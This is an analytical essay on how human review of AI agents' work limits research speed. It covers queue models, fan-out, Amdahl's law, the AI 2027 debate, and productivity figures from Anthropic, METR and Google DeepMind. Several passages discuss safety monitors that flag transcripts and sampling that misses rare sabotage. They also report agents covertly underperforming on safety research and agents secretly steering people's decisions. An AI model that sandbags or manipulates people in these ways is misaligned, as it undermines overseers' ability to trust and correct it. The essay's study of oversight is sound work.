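These figures assume that a single reviewer works at a steady rate and takes changes in order, and that changes arrive independently. If agents all finish overnight and submit together, the waits are longer. Waits also grow when review times vary more. At 9 changes a day, the average wait is 0.9 days, but it would be 0.45 days if every review took equally long and 2.25 days if the standard deviation of review times were twice their mean (c = 2). Adding a second reviewer helps most if the two share a queue. Two people sharing a queue of 18 changes a day get each change through in about half a day on average, compared with a full day if each has a separate queue of 9. However, Bartolucci and Vivo point out that the scarce capacity is often a few senior reviewers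 or specialists, and a research team may have only one person who understands a given experiment.

Errors that slip through review make the queue worse because they come back as repairs. Suppose a task done by hand takes a tenth of a day on average, with c = 1. With AI, the person spends only half that time checking, but one task in twenty fails later and takes another 0.8 days to fix. The average falls to 0.09 days, but at 5 tasks a day the formula gives a wait of about 0.18 days, up from 0.10, because an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. At 9.5 tasks a day, however, AI shortens the wait from 1.9 days to about 1.3, because even a small saving in average time helps a reviewer who is nearly overloaded.

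Their model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so reviewers have reason to let more low-risk drafts through and look less closely at the rest. If reviewers behave this way, a short queue may only mean that they have lowered their standards.

A sudden surge in flagged activity can overwhelm human reviewers even if they can handle the normal load. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident in which AI monitors flag 5,000 pieces of agent activity, while people can examine about 50 a week. Clearing the backlog at that rate would take about 100 weeks. Reviewers could presumably speed up in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues say it is unclear whether that would be enough.

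### How many agents one person can direct

Research on robots offers a way to estimate how many agents one person can keep busy. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots a person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (time a robot can run alone + attention it needs) / attention it needs.

If an agent works alone for 60 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of a researcher's attention, the fan-out, or the number of agents one researcher can keep busy, is 70/10 = 7. While the researcher deals with one agent, the other six keep working.

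Now suppose the agent does the same hour of work in 12 minutes. Fan-out falls to 22/10 = 2.2, and the researcher's total output doesn't rise, because the researcher can still restart only six agents an hour and each one does the same amount of work before it stops. Output rises only if the agents do more work between check-ins or the check-ins get shorter.

Olsen and Wood (2004) found the same thing in *Fan-out*, where people steered simulated robots through mazes to find targets. Average fan-out was 1.5 with robots that stopped at obstacles. With robots that could plan a way around nearby obstacles, it was 5.1, and it rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. When robots that bounced off obstacles moved five times as fast, fan-out dropped from 4.4 to 1.6 because the faster robots got stuck sooner.

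The basic formula is optimistic because each robot needs more attention as robots are added. The operator has more to monitor and must remember what each robot was doing when switching between them. Robots also wait while the operator is busy or hasn't noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the attention each vehicle needs. In their simulation of one person supervising several drones, this lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and by 36% when operators only had to step in for exceptions. The main cause was that operators lost track of the situation and didn't notice a drone needed them. In the research example, if each agent waits 20 minutes for the researcher, fan-out drops from 7 to 60/30 + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators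 did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, which suggests a reviewer shouldn't plan to work near the 95% row of the queue table.

Newer systems can need very little attention. In four robot tasks in *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot ran for 17 to 41 minutes with only 21 to 45 seconds of human help. Ten such robots would take up 9% to 31% of an operator's time, but this estimate is based on tests with one robot and doesn't account for how long robots would wait if several got stuck at once. Better interfaces also help. People using the *ParallelPilot* (2026) interface for supervising several coding agents finished more work in less time and expected to comfortably supervise 1.44 more agents. Most had little experience with parallel agents, so their expectation is weak evidence of how many they could handle. Neither paper measures how many agents one person can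 supervise in safety research, where reading one result may take far longer than freeing a stuck robot.

### The growing cost of each remaining step

Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law to argue that companies will find it increasingly hard to keep people involved. Once AI does most of the process, the remaining human steps limit its speed. Each step a company hands over then gives a larger speedup than the one before, so the company gives up more and more speed by keeping people in the remaining steps. They expect the pressure to automate to be strongest when companies race each other and believe that an early lead could become permanent.

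The arithmetic is right if the steps happen one after another. Split the 10 human days of the example into five steps of 2 days each, with AI at 50 times human speed:

| Human steps left | Project time | Speedup from the latest handover | Projects a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.8 days | n/a | 31 |
| 4 | 9.8 days | 1.20 | 37 |
| 3 | 7.9 days | 1.25 | 46 |
| 2 | 5.9 days | 1.33 | 62 |
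| 1 | 4.0 days | 1.49 | 92 |
| 0 | 2.0 days | 1.98 | 183 |

Every handover saves the same 1.96 days, but the first allows 6 more projects a year and the last allows 90 more. A company that valued every project equally would therefore be under the most pressure to give up the last human step, though 90 more projects may not bring 90 times the benefit of one. The company is likely to have had a reason for keeping that last step, which might be the decision to release a model, and the table doesn't include the harm a wrong decision would do.

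### Can people stay involved without causing the delay?

The argument assumes the human steps stay the same size, but people can do less of the work as agents do more. To keep the speed cost at 1.4 while AI goes from 5 to 50 times human speed, the human share would have to fall from 10% of the original time to about 0.8%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review, derives a similar result for queues. If review capacity is fixed and submissions keep growing, the backlog stays bounded only if the share that people review shrinks as fast as submissions grow. A reviewer with time for 10 changes a day can read 10% of them when there are 100 a day, but only 1% when there are 1,000.

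AI companies already rely heavily on sampling in their dedicated safety reviews. According to Anthropic's figures, as cited by Pistillo and colleagues, its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them. Whether a sample catches a problem depends on how common the problem is. If 10% of outputs share a flaw, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one flawed output. If one output in 1,000 is sabotaged, the chance of including it is 3%. Random sampling therefore works well for estimating an ordinary error rate but will usually miss rare sabotage, so companies need monitors to choose what people read, and those monitors can miss things too.

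The amount of human review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

The human share can also shrink in other ways. Liang accepts that automated tests can remove almost all the work of checking, and that one high-level instruction can settle many smaller decisions. An agent that learned a person's preferences during a task would need fewer and fewer instructions, and Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail. More reliable agents can also go longer between checks. If errors are independent, keeping an 80% chance that a stretch of work contains no error requires a check every 22 steps when each step succeeds 99% of the time, but only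 every 223 steps at 99.9%. Liang regards such gains as slow and expensive, but by this formula a tenfold drop in the error rate removes about nine checks in ten. The human share is hardest to shrink in frontier research, where the decisions are new and often no automatic test can be used to tell whether they were right.

People can also work while experiments run, for example by reading yesterday's results while the agents start the next test. If all 10 human days in the example could overlap with the AI's work, people would cause no delay until AI became nine times as fast as people had been, which would cut its 90 days to 10. Beyond that, the agents would run out of work before the people finished. At s = 50, the directed project would take 10 days and the automated one, with the same overlap, 1.8. The speed cost would be 5.6, only slightly below the 5.9 without overlap. Overlap helps much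 more if long training runs keep the machines busy anyway. However, agents that go ahead before a review may have to discard work if the reviewer finds a mistake.

A human step delays the result only if it is on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. If a training run takes five days and a person spends three of those days reviewing a side analysis, the review adds no delay. Pistillo and colleagues support their argument with Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, but a session can wait for hours without delaying the project if the project depends on something else in the meantime. Choosing the next experiment and approving a large training run are usually on the critical path, however, because the work that follows depends on them.

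Another option is to leave the human steps alone and give the agents more to do between them. Liang mentions Gustafson's law, which says that people with more computing power tend to tackle larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. In the 28-day project, AI works for 18 days. At 50 times human speed, it could do 900 days of human work in that time instead of 90. The project would still take 28 days, but the agents would do ten times as much work. This only works if people can absorb the results within their 10 days.

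### The debate over AI 2027

A long forum debate about AI 2027, a 2025 forecast in which AI passes human ability within a few years, focused on how far Amdahl's law limits AI research. The forecast estimates that reaching superintelligence would take well over a century if people did the research without AI's help or more computing power. It then assumes that AI speeds up the research by a factor of 5 once it can replace the best programmers, 25 once it can replace the best researchers, and eventually 250 and then 2,000.

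The post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such speedups require nearly every part of the work to get faster. AI research also includes collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and much else. In the comments, the post's author gives an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI fails to help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at human speed, and the whole process can go at most 100 times faster. For a 2,000-fold speedup, less than 0.05% of the work could stay at human speed.

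AI 2027 had anticipated the objection and answered that AI could choose much better experiments, so progress could more than double even if each experiment took as long to run as before. In the formula, this reduces the amount of work instead of speeding it up. The post's author replied that good choices can't make up for every slow step, and that AI will probably learn to choose experiments well only after it has learned to run them.

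Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed the author's mind by pointing out that each milestone in the forecast refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill. An AI that counts as a superhuman researcher must beat people at every step that would otherwise hold up the work, so no step is left at human speed. According to another comment, if AI were only as good as people at the ten difficult activities but 30 times faster, the limit would rise from 100-fold to 3,000-fold. On this view, the serious constraint is computing power, and the question is how much more a better researcher could learn with the same amount.

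A follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdraws the claim that Amdahl's Law would limit progress after each milestone. It instead suggests that if the milestones require such broad ability, AI may take longer to reach them, particularly on messy tasks where success is hard to check. It also still questions whether such large speedups are possible with a fairly fixed supply of computing power, data and human experts.

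Greenblatt's reply works because the forecast's AI can do everything and is allowed to, so it doesn't apply to a process in which people keep some steps on purpose. Suppose people kept 1% of the original work, or one day of a 100-day project. If we use the forecast's multipliers as values of s, the speed cost would be 1.24 at 25 times human speed, about 3.5 at 250 times and about 21 at 2,000 times. At 2,000 times human speed, AI alone would finish the project in 72 minutes.

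## Review backlogs and agents left waiting

When agents write more than people can review, changes wait longer, senior developers set aside their own work to keep up, or the company lets through changes that nobody has read. Studies of software teams have found signs of all three. Only the longer waits show up as delay, so human review can look fast at a company where nobody reviews much of the code.

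### How much more there is to review

In early 2026 Microsoft gave many of its engineers access to two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, estimated how much more code the early users merged as a result. They counted engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5 as early users. Using data from the previous 461 days, they modeled these engineers' daily output from that of colleagues who never used the tools. They then used the colleagues' later output to forecast what the early users would have merged without agents.

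Over the next 115 days, the early users merged 24% more pull requests than the forecast (95% interval, 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, as they should have. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

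The study didn't time reviews. It counts any pull request merged within 28 days, so one that waited three weeks counts the same as one merged within an hour. But 24% more changes can cause much longer waits if the reviewer is already busy. By the queue formula, if a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day and arrivals rise from 7.5 to 9.3 a day, the average time to get a change through rises from 0.4 days to 1.4.

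The increase was much larger at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not cap spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

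To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues used the fact that developers started at different times. Their preferred model is

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month's level + β × uses AI,

so it compares each developer's change in output with that of colleagues in the same month. With a further term for accumulated use, it puts the gain from AI at about 1.5 times by April 2026. The rest of the doubling reached everyone at once in early 2026, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. The size of the effect is uncertain in any case. Averaged over all months of use, it ranges from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and developers chose for themselves when to start.

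Reviewers had to handle the extra changes, whatever the cause. The company's total volume of changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

### Longer waits

At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. They took 22% longer from first commit to merge. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on them but didn't ask for more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues interpret as a shortage of reviewing time rather than a sign of worse code. But most of the extra time came after a reviewer had started. Authors could also have caused this delay, since someone handling changes from several agents may take longer to answer comments.

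Waits were longest for merged changes on which a person wrote at least one comment. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these took more than about 63 hours. That threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

Open-source projects also show signs of a backlog, though it is harder to connect to AI. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) analyzed all 33,228 pull requests merged up to June 2026 into vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running AI models. The figures below compare each project's earliest period in the data with January 2025 to June 2026, except for waiting times, which cover only the later period.

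| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Merged per month | 38 → 797 | 42 → 743 |
| Contributors per month | 12 → 274 | 14 → 186 |
| Comments per merged change | 0.87 → 3.63 | 0.74 → 2.81 |
| Median time to merge | 1.04 days | 0.62 days |
| Slowest tenth took more than | 16.8 days | 14.3 days |

Half of the merged changes were merged within about a day, while one in ten took two weeks or more. The typical change stayed small, at around 20 added lines, so larger changes don't explain the growing discussion. For every 100 pull requests opened in a month, merges fell from 69 to 54 at vLLM and from 70 to 62 at SGLang. The unmerged pull requests include rejected and abandoned changes as well as those still waiting, and the merge times exclude all of them.

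Li and colleagues couldn't observe which changes AI wrote. Bot accounts submitted less than 0.2% of the merged changes, and the paper concludes that people drove the growth, but this count misses agent-written code that developers submit from their personal accounts. A better reason to doubt that AI drove the growth is that most of it came from more people taking part. Merged changes per contributor went from about 3.2 to 2.9 a month in vLLM and from 3.0 to 4.0 in SGLang. Popular projects can build up a review backlog without AI.

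### Senior developers' own work

A backlog may never form if experienced people drop other work to prevent it. *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers by Increasing Maintenance Burden* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) follows open-source projects after the introduction of GitHub Copilot. Output rose, mainly because less experienced contributors wrote more. The new code needed more rework, and core developers did much of it. They reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code of their own.

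Reviewing alone probably can't account for a loss that large. If a core developer had spent a fifth of the week on reviews, reviewing 6.5% more would take another 1.3% of the week. Repairing other people's code could explain more of the loss, and so could project changes unrelated to Copilot. The study covers an assistant that suggested code as people typed, so it doesn't show how much time reviewers lose to agents that submit whole changes.

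No such loss is apparent at the company with the doubling order, where senior engineers produced 42% more pull requests once they adopted AI and staff engineers, the next level up, produced 39% more. But the estimate excludes anything that affected everyone after the order, which may include the heavier review load. Reviewers also limited the time they spent. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and most of the added reviews were approvals without a comment.

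Agents can also free up time for review. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a principal-level developer whose coding tasks often needed five to ten clarifying prompts, with each round taking 10 to 15 minutes. The developer worked on design documents, meetings and colleagues' pull requests while waiting, and said "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task".

A study that measures only how long agents wait for review will miss delays to the reviewers' own research. If a senior safety researcher reviews every agent's results by evening, no agent waits long, but the researcher's own experiment may be delayed by a month.

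### Changes that nobody read

The company with the doubling order kept up mostly by having people review a smaller share of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Combined with the growth in volume, these shares give a rough picture of what happened to each 100 pull requests' worth of work:

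| | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. The number of changes with no human review grew ninefold. The amount of code that went unread is less certain, because about half of all pull requests were approved without comment, which a reviewer can do after reading the code carefully or without reading it at all.

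Skipping review also made the company look faster. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged changes took more than about 66 hours, and this figure fell in early 2026. Changes that people commented on were still slower than before the surge, but they made up a smaller share of merged changes. Suppose a commented review always takes 70 hours and everything else takes 5. If people comment on 48% of changes, the average is 36 hours. If they comment on 21%, the average drops to 19 hours, although no review has become faster.

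Humans are no longer directing the changes that merge without their review, so the short waits for those changes are not evidence that human direction slows research only a little. A slowdown factor for review calculated from average merge times would fall as people read less, and would approach 1 once they read nothing. A useful figure needs to count only the changes that people examined and report what share of all changes those were.

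The company's quality measures didn't get noticeably worse. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same code. These measures would show a sudden collapse in quality, but not defects nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain. They also don't show whether the automated reviewers caught the problems that people would have caught.

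Anthropic acknowledged similar pressure in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, warning that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" (quoted in Pistillo and colleagues).

In safety monitoring at these companies, by contrast, a flagged transcript usually doesn't stop the agent's work. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. Anthropic reports that people almost always review the transcripts selected for them within a week. Slow review adds little to the time research takes, since the agents keep working, but a misbehaving agent can do harm before someone steps in.

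### What "80% idle" means

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, is the source of the 80% figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite for the time Claude sessions spend waiting for people. By August, according to the study, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced.

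Press coverage does not make it entirely clear whether the 80% is a share of session delays or of total session time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes it as a share of session delays in the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. If delays of all kinds took up half of a session, waiting for people would take up only 40% of the session, and removing those waits would make it 1.7 times as fast. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, writes that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which fits a share of total session time much better.

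On that reading, a 100-minute session contains 20 minutes of work, so without the waits it could finish at most five times as fast. If the agent needed another 10 minutes to check things that the person would have told it, the session would finish 3.3 times as fast. Some of the waiting also delays nothing, for example when an agent has answered a question and the person leaves the window open until the next one comes up.

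Nor does a high idle share mean that people are wasting their agents. Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 12 minutes of a person's attention before it can continue. The person moves from one session to the next without a break where possible:

| Open sessions | Time each session is idle | Rounds of work per hour, all sessions | Time per round in one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.5 | 24 minutes |
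| 2 | 50% | 5 | 24 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 5 | 60 minutes |
| 10 | 90% | 5 | 120 minutes |

With two sessions, the person is already fully occupied, as the fan-out formula predicts. Opening three more raises the agents' idle share to 80% and makes each task take two and a half times as long, without changing total output. Closing the other sessions therefore speeds up a single urgent result, but someone with five equally important tasks gets through the same number of rounds either way.

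How much full automation would add to total output depends on computing power. Five agents that never waited would complete 25 rounds an hour instead of 5 if there were enough chips to run them all at once. If the chips could run only one agent at a time, the total would stay at 5, because five sessions that each work a fifth of the time already use that capacity. A waiting session generates no text and uses very little computing power, which leaves the chips free for other sessions. Hochstein notes that the Anthropic study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

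The idle share also depends on how people spend their day. If an agent finishes 12 minutes into an hour-long meeting, it sits idle for the other 48 minutes, or 80% of the hour. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Wilmers and colleagues also describe employees taking on "meta-work", such as building tools that show what their agents are doing. This takes attention away from the agents, though it may shorten future waits.

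### Reviewing an experiment instead of a code change

Much of what safety researchers review is ordinary code, and the software studies are a reasonable guide to that part of their work. A team that maintains a system for testing models gets the same sort of pull requests as a software company, and often has the same shortage of people who know the code.

Reviewing an experiment also requires judging whether it supports its conclusion. Suppose an agent reports that a monitor catches 95% of attempts to tamper with experiments. The code is correct and passes every automated test, but the agent generated all the attempts from a single prompt, and the monitor detects them by an odd phrase they share. Reading the code change wouldn't reveal this problem. A reviewer has to read the attempts, think about what else could produce a score of 95%, and perhaps ask for another run with different examples.

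Li and colleagues describe the same problem in bioinformatics, where a program can run without errors and produce correctly formatted output that is biologically invalid. They didn't study any bioinformatics teams, so this is an argument rather than a finding.

How long this kind of review takes depends little on the number of lines changed. A three-line edit to a scoring script can alter every result in a paper. These reviews will probably take longer than code reviews and vary more in length, which lengthens the queue, and fewer people can do them. But there may be far fewer of them, since one report can cover two hundred runs. None of the four studies timed this work, so the 20% delay at the company with the doubling order can't be applied to it.

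Unread results are also riskier in research than in software. When a faulty change breaks a product, users complain and the company can revert it. A false finding that a monitor works may go unnoticed, and the next experiments will build on it. A stable revert rate would therefore do little to reassure a safety team. Agents may not always do their best, either. OpenAI's public incident reports include one on covert underperformance in safety research tasks.

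Reading the work doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial on research decisions in which each participant worked with an AI agent secretly instructed to favor one option. The participants chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure alone doesn't show how strongly the agents influenced them.

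## What AI companies report about their own speed

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published figures on how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic's range from a 50% gain in productivity to eight times as much code, while Google reports no significant acceleration of its research as a whole. AI improved between the first and last of these measurements, but the companies also measured very different things.

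### Anthropic's 2025 staff survey

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). On average, they said that Claude made them 50% more productive and that they used it in 59% of their daily work. They estimated that a year earlier these figures had been 20% and 28%. One in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity. Anthropic recruited respondents through internal channels and by approaching people directly, so they weren't a random sample. Its best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which are now far out of date.

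Anthropic considers the 50% figure roughly consistent with the number of merged pull requests per engineer per day, which rose by 67% when its engineering organization adopted Claude Code. That measure covers only engineers, has no control group, and counts a one-line fix the same as a new system.

In almost every category of task, people said they spent slightly less time and produced considerably more when they used Claude. The answers about time were split, though. Some people reported spending much longer on tasks because they had to debug and clean up Claude's code, or because it took effort to understand code they hadn't written. Anthropic couldn't tell what people did with the time they saved.

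Some of the extra output was work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as interactive dashboards and small tools. Respondents put this at 27% of their Claude-assisted work. If Claude-assisted work made up 59% of output, these new tasks made up about 16% of it, and leaving them out lowers the uplift from 1.5 to about 1.26. (This assumes that people counted the new tasks in full when they estimated their 50% gain, which they may not have done.)

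More than half of the survey's respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to AI, though some may have taken that to mean no checking at all and others light checking. In usage data, Claude Code took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. At those rates, a task of 200 actions would stop 10 times instead of 20. If each stop lasted 15 minutes, the waiting would fall from five hours to two and a half, but the data doesn't include the length of the stops.

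### Four times the output and eight times the code

A March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams produced a much higher figure. The median respondent estimated that with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that the true gain was probably somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate their gains. The company still considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

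The rise from 1.5 to 4 in seven months isn't a measured trend, because the two surveys asked different questions. The first figure is also an average for engineers and researchers across the company, while the second is a median for research teams. Better models probably explain much of the rise, but the surveys can't show how much.

Anthropic's code counts rose even more, with the typical engineer merging eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked longer on their own. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write,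 which removes one reason to pad the count, but agents can still write long-winded code.

Lines of code track human effort only loosely, as a rough calculation shows. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged in May 2026. The rest, just under 20% of eight times the 2024 volume, would be as much as 1.6 times what engineers merged in 2024, when they still wrote nearly all the code themselves. Engineers are unlikely to have started typing more. Anthropic explains that its method misses some of Claude's lines and that the remainder includes code generated by other programs.

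Some of the new work is clearly valuable but would greatly inflate any estimate based on time saved. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. An estimate based on time saved would count all four years, although Anthropic gives the project as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without AI.

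Anthropic's largest figure, 52, measures how much faster a program runs after Claude improves it, not how much faster research gets done. For each new model, the company gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The score depends on how inefficient the original code was and doesn't account for how long the improvements took to make.

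### Greenblatt's objections to the fourfold figure

Anthropic first reported the March poll in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic also wrote in the card that doubling its overall rate of progress with AI "would require uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed uplift was 4, a doubling would require an uplift of about 40.

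Ryan Greenblatt, whose objection settled part of the AI 2027 debate, disputes both numbers in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The first problem is that "productivity" could mean several things:

- *Serial labor acceleration:* how many times faster everyone would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, for the company to get as much done without AI.
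- *Parallel labor acceleration:* how many times more employees of the same kind the company would need without AI.
- *Current work acceleration:* how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- *Share of work done by AI:* for example, the fraction of code that AI wrote.

The same number means much more under some of these definitions than others. Hiring four times as many people is less useful than having everyone work four times as fast, because more people have to coordinate and some steps can't be done at the same time. Last week's work is also a poor guide, because people choose tasks that suit the tools they have.

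Greenblatt's own guess is a serial labor acceleration of about 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt has low confidence in both numbers, and believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the true figure were 4, Greenblatt would expect much faster AI development, and the median forecast for an AI that can fully automate coding would move from four years away to about 1.3.

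One Anthropic employee said that people have the ideas, and that models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. If that is right and nothing else got faster, Amdahl's law implies that research as a whole would go four times as fast if implementing and testing used to take up 83% of the time, and 1.55 times as fast if they took up 39%. Both results are compatible with the employee's experience, which helps to show that the two sides disagree about how much of a researcher's time used to go into everything else.

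The second dispute is over how much uplift it takes to double overall progress. Greenblatt estimates

research speed = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45.

In this estimate, about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and one-third from larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't speed up. A serial acceleration of 4 makes research about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress takes an acceleration of about 5.3. Greenblatt reports that it would take an acceleration of about 8 under a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

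The exponent of 0.55 is itself a guess, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With computing power held fixed, overall progress speeds up by these factors:

| Serial labor acceleration | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 40 | 2.35 | 5.40 | 9.15 |

Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases below about thirtyfold, so the last row may be unreliable. But at the lowest exponent, a 40-fold acceleration gives slightly more than a doubling, which is close to Anthropic's claim. Anthropic may therefore believe that research depends more on computing power than Greenblatt thinks it does. Greenblatt asks Anthropic to publish the model behind its claim or let outsiders review it.

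Later evidence favors Greenblatt on this point. In October 2026, METR assessed that AI was likely helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. For that to fit the system card, uplift would have had to rise from 4 to about 40 in six months. The comparison is inexact because METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities.

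Greenblatt also criticizes Anthropic's argument in the system card that even if AI had caused a recent jump in capabilities, earlier models would have been responsible, not the one under assessment. If weaker models had sped up research that much, a stronger one would presumably speed it up more.

Greenblatt also complains about secrecy. When the system card came out, the public didn't know the poll's exact question or how long people had spent on it, and nobody outside Anthropic could use the model to estimate the uplift independently. Anthropic later explained that respondents compared their output with what it would be without any AI models, on projects they would have pursued regardless. That rules out one meaning, the share of work done by AI, but respondents could still have meant any of the other three.

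### METR's survey of value and speed

METR designed its early-2026 survey of technical workers partly to fix such problems. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. They reported median gains of 3 times in speed and 1.4 to 2 times in value. The range for value comes from three differently worded questions.

METR asked people three questions about the value of their work. The first was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. These two measures are close to Greenblatt's serial and parallel labor acceleration, applied to one person. The third question was what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers 2 months to the first question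 should answer one half to the third, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers. METR also expected people to give a higher number for copies than for months, since copies have to coordinate, but found no clear sign of this.

METR separates value from speed because answers about speed can overstate AI's benefit by fully counting extra tasks that people take on only because AI makes them quick. They can also understate the benefit when AI makes possible a valuable task that the researcher couldn't have done without it. METR expects the overstatement to be larger, and suspects that Anthropic's survey respondents also counted the tasks they now do with AI instead of the ones they would have done without it.

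METR has several reasons to doubt even the value answers. Its own employees gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they know that developers in its first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two value questions. Only two had public work that METR could check, and it is confident that both overstated their gains.

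Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. More than a third of the respondents were academics or PhD students, so the medians can't be taken as estimates for staff at a leading AI company. METR would like to see the survey repeated inside those companies, preferably by asking managers or productivity researchers how much more value employees produce. Greenblatt would ask employees who understand the different definitions, even if they aren't a representative sample.

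### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research and development. It also found that some components of this work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

According to Google's report, as summarized in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with roughly that level of AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide the AI repeatedly or to contribute.

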